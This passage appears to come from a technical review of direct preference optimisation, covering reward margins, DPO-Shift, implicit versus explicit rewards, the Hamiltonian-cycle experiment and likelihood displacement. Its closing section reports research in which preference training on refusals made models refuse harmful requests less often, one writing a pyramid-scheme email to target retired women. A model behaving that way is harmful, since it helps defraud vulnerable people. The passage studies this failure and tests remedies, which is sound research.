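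The runs with the largest gaps between chosen and rejected responses did not produce the best answers. For DPO and IPO on the 7B model, very large gaps came with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. With 32 pairs per step and 62,600 pairs in the UltraFeedback training set, that is about halfway through the first pass. The best results usually had middling likelihoods for both kinds of response, rather than the highest for chosen responses and the lowest for rejected ones.

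The best distance from the reference model also depends on the starting model, so a divergence limit that works for one model may not work for another. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller $\beta$ improved the win rate on Mistral-Base even though it increased the divergence, but that a large $\beta$, such as 10, sometimes worked better with Llama-3-Instruct. They suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

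Longer answers do not fully explain the decline. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the DPO objective, the 2.8B model still over-optimised, possibly more than before. Shi and colleagues found no significant correlation between the likelihood of chosen responses and the length of the model's answers. Length did explain some of the variation in implicit reward in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, more for the 1B model than for the larger ones, and more when the models had stayed close to the reference.

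### What a correlation across checkpoints can hide

Rafailov and colleagues also plotted win rate against reward accuracy. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both ranked the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, there was no visible relationship. Training loss did not predict win rate any better than reward accuracy did.

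This is good evidence against choosing a checkpoint by its reward accuracy, but a correlation near zero doesn't mean that the measures are unrelated. Suppose reward accuracy at five checkpoints is 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, while the win rate is 40%, 50%, 55%, 50% and 40%. The correlation is exactly zero, even though the win rate rises steadily with reward accuracy up to 65% and falls after that. Win rates in these experiments do rise and then fall, so a single correlation for a whole run may average an early period when reward accuracy is a useful guide with a later one when it is misleading.

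High correlations, by contrast, can overstate how closely two measures are related. Nearly everything changes steadily during training, and any two quantities with a trend will correlate, whether or not one affects the other. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models wrote longer and longer answers even after their real quality had stopped improving. Early in such a run, length would look like an excellent measure of quality. Neighbouring checkpoints also share almost all their training, so twenty checkpoints from one run provide much less evidence than twenty independent runs.

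Experiments that deliberately change a setting, such as those with $s$ and $\gamma$, give better evidence about causes, but they don't isolate the effect of a single measure. A larger $\gamma$ both raised SimPO's reward accuracy and lowered the likelihood of its chosen responses, so either change could have harmed the answers, or both could be side effects of something else. Even a measure that tracks quality well within one run may be useless for comparing two runs on different data.

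### The likelihood of chosen responses

Some developers respond to these problems by monitoring the likelihood of chosen responses or adding a loss term that keeps it high. The evidence suggests that a moderate fall in this likelihood is harmless and may even accompany improvement.

One reason is that the fall partly measures distance from the reference model. Developers often prepare a reference model by fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, so those responses resemble its own output. Rafailov and colleagues use this to approximate the average log-ratio on chosen responses:

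$$\mathbb{E}\,[\Delta(y_w)] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, not the policy's. It is zero at the start of training and can't be negative, so if the approximation holds, the average log-ratio must fall as soon as the policy differs from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the size of this fall and found that it rose and then declined, as before.

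Shi and colleagues also found that in open-ended writing, slightly lower likelihoods often went with better answers, while very high ones did not. A quadratic curve fitted this relationship with a typical error about a quarter lower than a straight line's, but that alone is modest support because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. On factual recall, however, models that gave chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better on two sets of trivia and search questions.

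A direct attempt to keep chosen responses likely comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*. Their method multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $f$, usually between 0.5 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shift}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - f\,\beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

Rearranging the terms inside $\sigma$ shows why this involves a trade-off:

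$$\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - f\,\beta\,\Delta(y_l) = f\,M_{\text{reward}} + (1-f)\,\beta\,\Delta(y_w)$$

The loss rewards a mixture of the reward margin and the chosen response's implicit reward. Lowering $f$ moves weight from the margin to the chosen response's reward. When $f$ is above 1, the weight on the chosen response's reward is negative, and the loss can fall because both responses become less likely by the same amount. Yang and colleagues tried $f = 1.05$, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

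Their experiments with Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B show the expected trade-off. Smaller values of $f$ gave chosen responses a higher probability but reduced reward accuracy. Values of 0.9 and 0.95 raised the probability of chosen responses at almost no cost to the margin. The effect on answers was less clear. These are scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4o marked out of 10:

| Training | Llama 3-8B | Qwen 2-7B |
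|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.65$ | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.8$ | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| DPO-Shift, $f = 0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| DPO ($f = 1$) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

From 0.5 to 0.8, MT-Bench scores rose with reward accuracy while the chosen responses became less likely, so in this range reward accuracy was a better guide to answer quality than the likelihood of the chosen responses. Above 0.8 there is no clear pattern. Yang and colleagues tested 16 settings on each model, including some that changed $f$ during training. Seven beat DPO for Llama, but only three did for Qwen. The best gains were about 0.2 points. Meng and colleagues warn that MT-Bench separates methods poorly and that small differences on it may be random.

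The clearest contrast is at $f = 0.95$. Yang and colleagues report perplexity on held-out chosen responses, which is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token. Perplexity was 19.0 for DPO and 4.5 for DPO-Shift, or -2.94 and -1.50 in log-probability per token. Over a 200-token response, that is a difference of almost 290 in total log-probability. Although DPO-Shift made the chosen responses much more likely, at the same $f$ it scored slightly below DPO for Llama and equalled it for Qwen on MT-Bench, which tests the model's own answers.

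DPO-Shift consistently beat DPO in a separate win-rate test when $f$ was close to 1. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was given both models' answers and a reference answer from the dataset, with instructions to consider general quality and which answer was closer in meaning to the reference. The second criterion favours a method designed to keep the model close to the dataset's chosen responses, so the result is weaker evidence of better writing than an ordinary win rate.

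### Margins and correct answers in 2026

Mathematics problems don't need a judge of quality, because software can check the final answer. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) used such problems to study training on questions that a model already answers reliably. They took 2,302 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, that Qwen3-1.7B-Base had answered correctly in all eight attempts. Since every answer was correct, they paired the best and worst solutions by a quality score, then trained with DPO.

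Three versions of the experiment differed in where that score came from. In one, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, compared the solutions. In another, the small model judged its own solutions. In the third, the preferred solutions were those the small model had written with the least uncertainty about its next token. Before DPO, the small model answered 67.8% of the test questions correctly.

| Source of the score | Reward margin during training | Accuracy on GSM8K test |
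|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | grew steadily | 75.5% |
| The model's own certainty | highest | 71.2% |
| The model as its own judge | stayed near zero | 69.3% |

The run with the highest margin therefore did not have the highest accuracy. The margins were still somewhat informative, since the run whose margin stayed near zero also had the lowest accuracy of the three. But each run used its own pairs, and some preferences are easier to learn than others. A preference for solutions that the model was already certain about may be especially easy to learn, because the model can widen the margin by becoming more certain in general. Hiss and colleagues also tried several values of $\beta$ and kept the best for each method, so the margins may not even be on the same scale.

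In a second comparison, on long chains of additions and subtractions, the two curves are closer together. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution, which Hiss and colleagues picked either at random or using the model's own judgments. The margin grew throughout training in both cases, but accuracy stopped improving halfway through with random picks and three quarters of the way through with judged picks. The final accuracies were 29.6% and 34.9%, respectively. The paper's text defines this margin as a difference in log-probability under the current policy, but its chart shows implicit rewards, so it is unclear whether the calculation included the reference model.

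Hiss and colleagues also varied $\beta$ while keeping the learning rate and the number of passes fixed. They trained on easy arithmetic chains, with pairs that the model had judged itself, and tested on harder ones:

| Training | Correct on a single attempt | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 51.5% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 5.1% | 26.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 8.8% | 38.0% |
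| DPO, $\beta = 2$ | 12.8% | 52.0% |
| DPO, $\beta = 5$ | 13.6% | 53.0% |

With $\beta$ at the common value of 0.1, DPO halved the model's accuracy. The drop resembles the over-optimisation in the 2024 experiments, and because accuracy was measured by checking answers, a language-model judge's taste can't have caused it. However, the self-judged pairs were unreliable, as the model's rankings of its own solutions agreed only weakly with Qwen3-30B's. Hiss and colleagues think this noise explains why DPO needed such a large $\beta$. Without divergences or margins for these runs, it isn't possible to tell how much of the damage came from bad labels and how much from moving too far from the reference model.

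### Drift and ordinary overfitting

The measures probably diverge because the preference pairs stay fixed while the model changes. At the start, the pairs may resemble what the model would write, particularly if developers have fine-tuned it on the chosen responses. Improvements in ranking those responses then have a good chance of carrying over to new answers. As training moves probability elsewhere, the model increasingly writes answers that resemble neither response in any pair. The margins still accurately measure how the model scores the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones, but they become less informative about the answers it now writes.

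The DPO loss does little to prevent this. RLHF's penalty applies to whatever responses the policy generates, whereas DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset. Many policies can have the same margins on those responses but differ completely on all others. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the over-optimisation they observed to this lack of constraint. A related explanation, which Chen and colleagues offer as speculation, is that once the model is far from the reference, pushing the margin further may damage the writing ability it acquired before preference tuning.

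This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training examples that do not carry over to new examples of the same kind. The usual sign of overfitting is a rising loss on held-out pairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the test loss was still falling when the win rate began to decline. In Meng and colleagues' experiment, reward accuracy, also measured on held-out pairs, kept rising. In both cases, the models were getting better at ranking unfamiliar pairs while getting worse at writing answers. The early declines in the other two 2024 papers also fit this account, because they began before the models had seen any pair twice.

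Both problems can occur in the same run. Most of Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 and Pythia runs reached their lowest validation loss after one pass through the data, and ordinary overfitting followed. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would avoid the overfitting, but the win rate could already have peaked. Hiss and colleagues' arithmetic runs are harder to classify. Their margins appear to come from training pairs, and the runs could include up to four passes, so they may simply have overfitted.

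The drift explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it directly. A direct test would generate new responses at each checkpoint, have the same raters or judge label them, and compute the reward margin on these fresh pairs. If drift is the cause, accuracy on the fresh pairs should drop around when the win rate does, even while accuracy on the old pairs rises. If accuracy on the fresh pairs stays high, something else must be the cause. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that DPO-style methods are more effective when the model's own responses are added to the training data. This points towards drift, but the improvement could also have other causes.

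Until someone runs that test, the safest way to choose a checkpoint is to generate answers and evaluate them. Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that take less work to check, both based on the ten most probable next tokens. The first is a fall in entropy, meaning that probability becomes concentrated on fewer of the ten. For DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in answer quality. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising as the answers got worse, so this sign didn't appear. The second sign, which was useful in those runs, is a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens. This fall makes the model more likely to pick an odd word or slip into another language.

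## Tasks with known answers: recognising a good response without producing one

A tuned model might rank responses well and still be unable to write a good one. Researchers can't test for this with ordinary preference data, because no program can check whether an open-ended answer is good. On a task with a definite right answer, they can test separately whether a model prefers correct responses and whether it writes them.

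Razin and colleagues used such a task to study why implicit rewards often rank unfamiliar responses less accurately than explicit reward models do. They started both kinds of model from the same language model and trained them on the same pairs with the same loss, so only the way of calculating the reward differed.

One common explanation is that implicit rewards are harder to learn. An explicit reward model only has to recognise good responses, while DPO changes the probabilities that the model writes with. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that DPO generalises worse because it learns to generate, which is usually harder than telling good answers from bad ones. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) show that RLHF and DPO have the same solution under idealised conditions. They suggest that RLHF often produces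 better models in practice because a simple reward model is easier to learn from preferences than a good policy is, and the reward model then narrows the search for a policy.

### Recognising Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues tested the first explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, since each step only has to follow an existing link, but no known method finds such routes efficiently in all large networks.

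Each prompt described a network of ten points with at least one Hamiltonian cycle. Both responses listed the ten points in some order, but only the chosen one formed a cycle. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 of these pairs with $\beta = 0.01$ and tested it on 200 more. They also had the DPO-trained model write one answer to every training and test prompt. The results are averages over three training runs:

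| Measure | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit reward leads by only two or three test pairs per run, which means little. More importantly, the model ranked nearly every pair correctly but never wrote a correct answer. Other learning rates, values of $\beta$ and network sizes gave similar results.

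Zero correct answers in about 3,600 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to roughly 0.08%. Random guessing would succeed much less often. In a network with a single cycle, a random ordering of the ten points has a 1 in 181,440 chance of forming it, and with ten cycles the chance is about 1 in 18,000. The model could therefore have become many times better than guessing without the test detecting it.

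The ranking task may also have been easier than it sounds. The average network had about 17 of the 45 possible links. If the rejected orderings were random, a typical one would have used about six links that did not exist, and a model could reject it after noticing any one of them. Accuracy of 99.3% on such pairs does not show that the model could spot a route with a single bad step.

### How a perfect ranking can leave good answers rare

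Theorem 1 of Razin and colleagues explains how recognition and generation can come apart. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if it scores every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. The proof constructs a policy whose implicit reward does this:

1. Take the reference model and multiply the probability of every correct response by $k = \exp(\delta/\beta)$. Leave the incorrect responses alone.
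2. Divide all the probabilities by their new total, so that they add up to one again.
3. Compare the implicit rewards. The division affects every response equally and cancels, so each correct response scores exactly $\delta$ above each incorrect one.

If the reference model answers correctly with probability $p$, the new policy does so with probability

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{pk}{1 - p + pk} \le p \exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{\beta}\Big)$$

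A perfect verifier therefore never has to raise the probability of a correct answer by more than a factor of $\exp(\delta/\beta)$, so a probability that starts out very small can remain very small.

Suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a billion attempts and $\beta$ is 0.1. The constructed policy then gives these results for three margins:

| Reward margin on every pair | Reward accuracy | DPO loss | Chance of a correct answer |
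|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.644 | 1 in 370 million |
| 1 | 100% | 0.313 | 1 in 45,000 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.127 | 33% |

Reward accuracy is perfect in all three cases, although the last policy is useful and the first is useless. The margin distinguishes the policies here, but only because it holds for every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect response.

The definition of a verifier also implies a minimum improvement in generation. If every correct response scores at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the odds of a correct answer must rise by a factor of at least $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. A true verifier with a large margin must therefore become much better at generating correct answers, unless its initial odds were close to zero. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the Hamiltonian experiment, the minimum factor is 22,026 for a margin of 0.1 and about $10^{43}$ for a margin of 1.

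The theorem's upper limit therefore doesn't fully explain why Pythia-1B wrote no correct cycles. The model's probability of a correct answer may have started extremely low, since the raw model was unlikely to write lists of points in the required format. Its implicit reward was also probably not a verifier in the theorem's sense. The test covered only incorrect orderings of the ten points, but the model could also write incomplete lists, repeated points or unrelated text. DPO can move probability to such responses without changing the ranking of any pair in the dataset.

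Either way, the experiment is evidence against the idea that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can rank well. It does not refute Swamy and colleagues' argument, which is about the quality of the final policy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating responses may help explain why DPO and RLHF models differ in quality.

### Why unfamiliar wording can mislead an implicit reward

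An implicit reward can also fail to recognise the better response. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise to new kinds of data compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of reward in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral 7B. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, neither had an advantage, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

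Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how each reward changes during training. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, which captures much of the text's meaning. An explicit reward model scores the representation of the complete response. An implicit reward instead depends on token probabilities, which the model computes using a separate set of weights for each token in its vocabulary.

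Suppose the representations stay fixed and the model takes one training step on a pair. For an explicit reward model, the reward of some other response $y'$ changes by

$$r_{\text{after}}(y') - r_{\text{before}}(y') = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{y'},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

Here $h$ is a response's representation, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive weight and the angle brackets measure how closely two representations align. If $y'$ resembles the chosen response more than the rejected one, its reward rises, even if it shares no words with either.

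For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares every token of $y'$ with every token of the training responses. It multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves. For a token $a$ in $y'$ and a token $b$ in the chosen response, the coefficient is

$$\rho = \mathbf{1}\{a = b\} - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $b$ and $a$. Suppose that at both positions the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and a third word 0.1, and that the chosen response contains "yes". The coefficient for "yes" is 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = +0.42. For "certainly" it is 0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.42 = -0.48. The two words mean nearly the same thing, but they compete for the same probability, so training on one can lower the reward of the other. The rejected response has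 the opposite effect, so training against "no" can raise the reward of "nope".

Theorem 2 of the same paper covers an extreme case of this, in which representations are fixed and each training response is a single token. DPO never adjusts the weights of tokens absent from the training responses. The reward margin between two such tokens therefore stays at zero, and the implicit reward's accuracy on them is exactly 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if their representations separate good responses from bad ones.

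*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* proposes dropping the log-softmax, the step that turns the model's raw token scores into log-probabilities. This would not help for one-token responses, because both share the same normalising term, which already cancels. It could make a difference for longer responses, where the two contexts diverge.

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on slightly longer responses, using statements that a model could agree or disagree with. The chosen responses agreed, in wordings such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreed. The researchers trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly". Both reward types ranked the original wordings perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward models still had 100% accuracy, while the implicit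 rewards had about 2%.

A score of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training had pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction, which the coefficients allow. The result is less general than it looks because the test repeated the same two agreeing and two disagreeing paraphrases across many prompts, which makes it closer to a few observations than to a hundred independent ones. Long responses also share many ordinary words with the training data, which should make such a complete reversal less likely.

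### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues then trained both reward types on more realistic data, using six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of models learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another from 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions from a dataset called RewardMATH. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives the average accuracy over the six models and three runs of each:

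| Test pairs | Chat training, explicit | Chat training, implicit | Maths training, explicit | Maths training, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
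| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit one on the paraphrases in every comparison, and usually on the translations too. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording, but the explicit models already led by 10.6 points on the original responses. Their lead was almost the same on the paraphrases, at 10.8 points, and smaller on the translations, at 2.9 points in French and 5.0 in Spanish. Rewording therefore did not reduce the implicit reward's accuracy noticeably more than the explicit models' accuracy.

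The paper's answer is that ordinary held-out responses already use different words from the training responses, so the weakness appears there too. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results weak evidence for the explanation. It also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding of no gap on held-out pairs from the training dataset. Different training schedules may partly explain this conflict. Razin and colleagues made five passes over a small dataset and reached over 99% accuracy on the training pairs with both reward types, while Lin and colleagues made one pass for explicit models and two for DPO.

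The maths training gives much stronger support. Both reward types scored about 97% on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's maths pairs the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit rewards scored 51.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Implicit rewards did as well as explicit reward models, or better, on several tests in subjects they were not trained on. They led on code after both kinds of training, by 7.6 and 13.6 points. After chat training, they led by 22.4 points on the RewardBench maths pairs that they could barely rank after maths training. The paper does not explain this advantage, but the results show that explicit reward models do not always generalise better.

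Further checks on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that neither the reference model nor the use of intermediate tokens causes the gap. Results were similar when the implicit reward left out the reference model, and when the explicit model averaged the representations of all the tokens. The researchers also trained models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. These models handled rewording much like the explicit ones, and scored 91.8% on the RewardBench maths pairs after maths training. The weakness therefore seems to come from scoring the response's own tokens rather than from using token probabilities in general. None of the checks divided the implicit reward by response length, so length could still explain part of the gap.

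### A DPO model as a judge of style

*RMGAP*, a newer benchmark, tests whether reward models can adapt to what a particular user wants. Zhou and Li (2026) collected 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as in formality, detail and technicality. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt for which that response was the most suitable of the four. For example, the terse, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while the long, casual one suits a request for help explaining the crime to teenagers.

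Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the suitable response scores higher. Best-of-four accuracy, which the paper calls best-of-N, requires it to outscore all three alternatives. Some of the results from May 2026 are:

| Model | Reward type | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 50% | 25% |
| Zephyr 7B Beta | implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
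| Tulu 3 8B DPO | implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B RM | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |

The two Tulu models are the closest comparison because they share an underlying model. The explicit one leads by 7.3 and 8.2 points. Zhou and Li take this as evidence that explicit rewards work better, but they tested released models and did not control the training data or settings, so the reward type may not be the only cause. The other explicit models differ even more, and one does no better than chance.

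The benchmark's implicit reward calculation may also have put the DPO models at a disadvantage. It sums the log-ratios without dividing by length, whereas Tulu 3's developers trained with length-normalised log-ratios. Terse responses average 528 tokens and verbose ones 1,117, so even a slight rise in confidence across all tokens would favour the verbose response, whatever the prompt asked for.

A score that depended only on length would rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt. Since each response is the right choice for one prompt in four, that ranking would give exactly 50% pairwise and 25% best-of-four accuracy. The DPO models are not far above those figures, so some of what they learned may be obscured by the effect of length on their scores.

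Another result in the benchmark makes this more plausible. Zhou and Li also scored responses by their log-likelihood under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without a reference model, giving each token 7% less weight than the one before. The first few dozen tokens determine nearly the whole score, so total length hardly matters. This measure reached 61.3% pairwise and 37.2% best-of-four accuracy, better than either DPO model's implicit reward. The underlying models differ, so this isn't a clean test, but scoring the Tulu DPO model per token would be an easy follow-up.

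### From ranking pairs to finding good answers

Reward accuracy estimates how often a model's implicit reward picks the labelled response in pairs from one source. It doesn't measure the total probability the model gives to good answers, or how well the reward would rank responses from other sources, including the model itself. High reward accuracy is therefore better evidence that a model can label or filter similar responses than that it can write good ones. Even for labelling, the type of reward can matter. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, and the final model's length-controlled win rate was 13.9% when an explicit reward model labelled the responses and 11.1% when an implicit reward did.

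A model that ranks answers well could in principle make up for poor generation by writing many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. This requires much higher accuracy than a pairwise test suggests. Suppose a model answers correctly once in 45,000 attempts, and its implicit reward ranks a wrong answer above the correct one 0.7% of the time, the error rate in the Hamiltonian test. Among 45,000 answers, about 315 wrong ones would score higher than the correct one.

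## Refusal tests: a better margin with worse or unchanged behaviour

Researchers can test refusal by giving a model harmful requests, letting it answer freely and counting how often it refuses. Someone or something still has to decide whether each answer is a refusal, but that is a much narrower question than whether one answer is better than another. If a developer trains a model to prefer refusals and the reward margin grows, the model should refuse more often. But in one experiment where the margin grew, the model refused far less often, and in another it still didn't refuse at all.

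### Where the lost probability goes

In likelihood displacement, the chosen response loses probability even though the reward margin grows, as in the first pair of the worked example. Other responses gain the probability that the chosen and rejected ones lose. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. The reward margin can be the same in both cases.

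They looked for catastrophic displacement in a very simple setting, with one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer whether it agreed. After a round of supervised training on the preferred answers, they trained three models with DPO on a single randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. These are some of the average results:

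| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" |
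| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to other forms of the preferred answer, such as a lower-case "yes", which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to answers with the opposite meaning.

This reversal was brief in the detailed results. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five training steps. After 25 steps, "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers, and a lower-case "no" had gained 0.90. In Gemma-2B, "No" was 0.84 above its starting probability after 100 steps, so the fall in the table was temporary. Training a model to prefer "No" can therefore make "Yes" more likely for a while, but the experiment doesn't show that the model ends up answering "Yes". Even a brief reversal could matter, because many DPO runs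 use each pair only once or twice.

### Why similar answers cause trouble

A token's probability depends on how closely its own vector of weights aligns with the model's hidden representation of the text so far. Training on one pair of one-token answers moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes at a rate proportional to

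$$\big\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \big\rangle + c$$

Here $W$ is a token's vector, and $c$ is the same for every such token. "No" and "Never" have similar meanings, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what they share. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the two vectors had a component of length 0.16 in the direction of "No" and one of length 3.14 at right angles to it. Training on this pair therefore hardly pushes the model in the direction of "No".

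A small invented example shows how increasing the margin of "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. Give each token one coordinate for negative meaning and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (-1, 0). "No" minus "Never" is (-0.5, -1), which points away from negative meaning because "Never" is the more negative word. Moving the hidden representation by twice this amount changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by -1, -3.5 and +1. Starting probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 44%, 2% and 54%. The log-probability margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2.5, and both reward accuracy and ranking accuracy count the pair as correct, but the model now answers "Yes" more than half the time.

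Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the preferred token. Razin and colleagues prove that if only those vectors could change, the preferred token in this one-token setting would never lose probability. An earlier explanation of displacement, the "squeezing effect", holds that lowering a rejected answer's probability mainly benefits answers that are already likely. The proof is a problem for this explanation because the mathematics behind it kept the hidden representations fixed.

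For longer responses, they derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden representations at every position in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

The first term measures how closely the two sums align, and the second subtracts the chosen sum's alignment with itself. When the score is high, lowering the rejected response's probability is likely to lower the chosen response's probability too, by more than training directly raises it. The formula simplifies the exact result by setting many coefficients to one, because most were positive in practice.

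The CHES score depends heavily on response length. If every hidden representation were the same unit vector, a pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 200-token rejected one would score 100 × 200 - 100², or +10,000. Swapping the lengths would give -20,000. A length-normalised version averages each response's hidden representations instead of summing them, so both pairs would score zero.

To test the original score, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by it, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's scores, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, though it rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Two simpler similarity measures, based on shared text and on the final hidden representations, did not predict the falls. However, high-scoring pairs tended to have longer rejected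 responses, so length may account for some of the score's success.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

The same paper then tested whether displacement matters for safety. SORRY-Bench is a benchmark whose basic version has 450 requests that a model should refuse. Razin and colleagues used 435 of them, about 370 for training and the rest for testing. They built the preference pairs from the models' own answers:

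1. Gemma-2B-IT or Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which both already refused most of the requests, wrote two answers to each one.
2. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always beat a non-refusal.
3. If both answers were of the same kind, a separate reward model picked the chosen one.

Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The researchers ran DPO for one pass through the data, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 32 pairs per update, or about 12 updates. The loss fell, but the refusal rate on the training requests also fell, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma. It fell by similar amounts on the test requests. One request was for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama refused in both of its original answers, but wrote the email after DPO.

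Anyone reading the training log would have seen little sign of the problem. In these experiments, the chosen response often stayed more probable than the rejected one, so even ranking accuracy could have looked good. The reward model's ranking of the refusals doesn't explain the result, because picking the chosen response at random in those pairs gave similar results.

Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. They added a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the likelihood of chosen responses. They also filtered the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, or about 18 pairs. Finally, they replaced the data with "gold" pairs, each with one refusal and one non-refusal written by other models and labelled by people.

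| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | -48.1 | -59.2 | fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +28.6 | +20.2 | did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | -27.7 | -45.7 | rose, and by more than with the supervised term |
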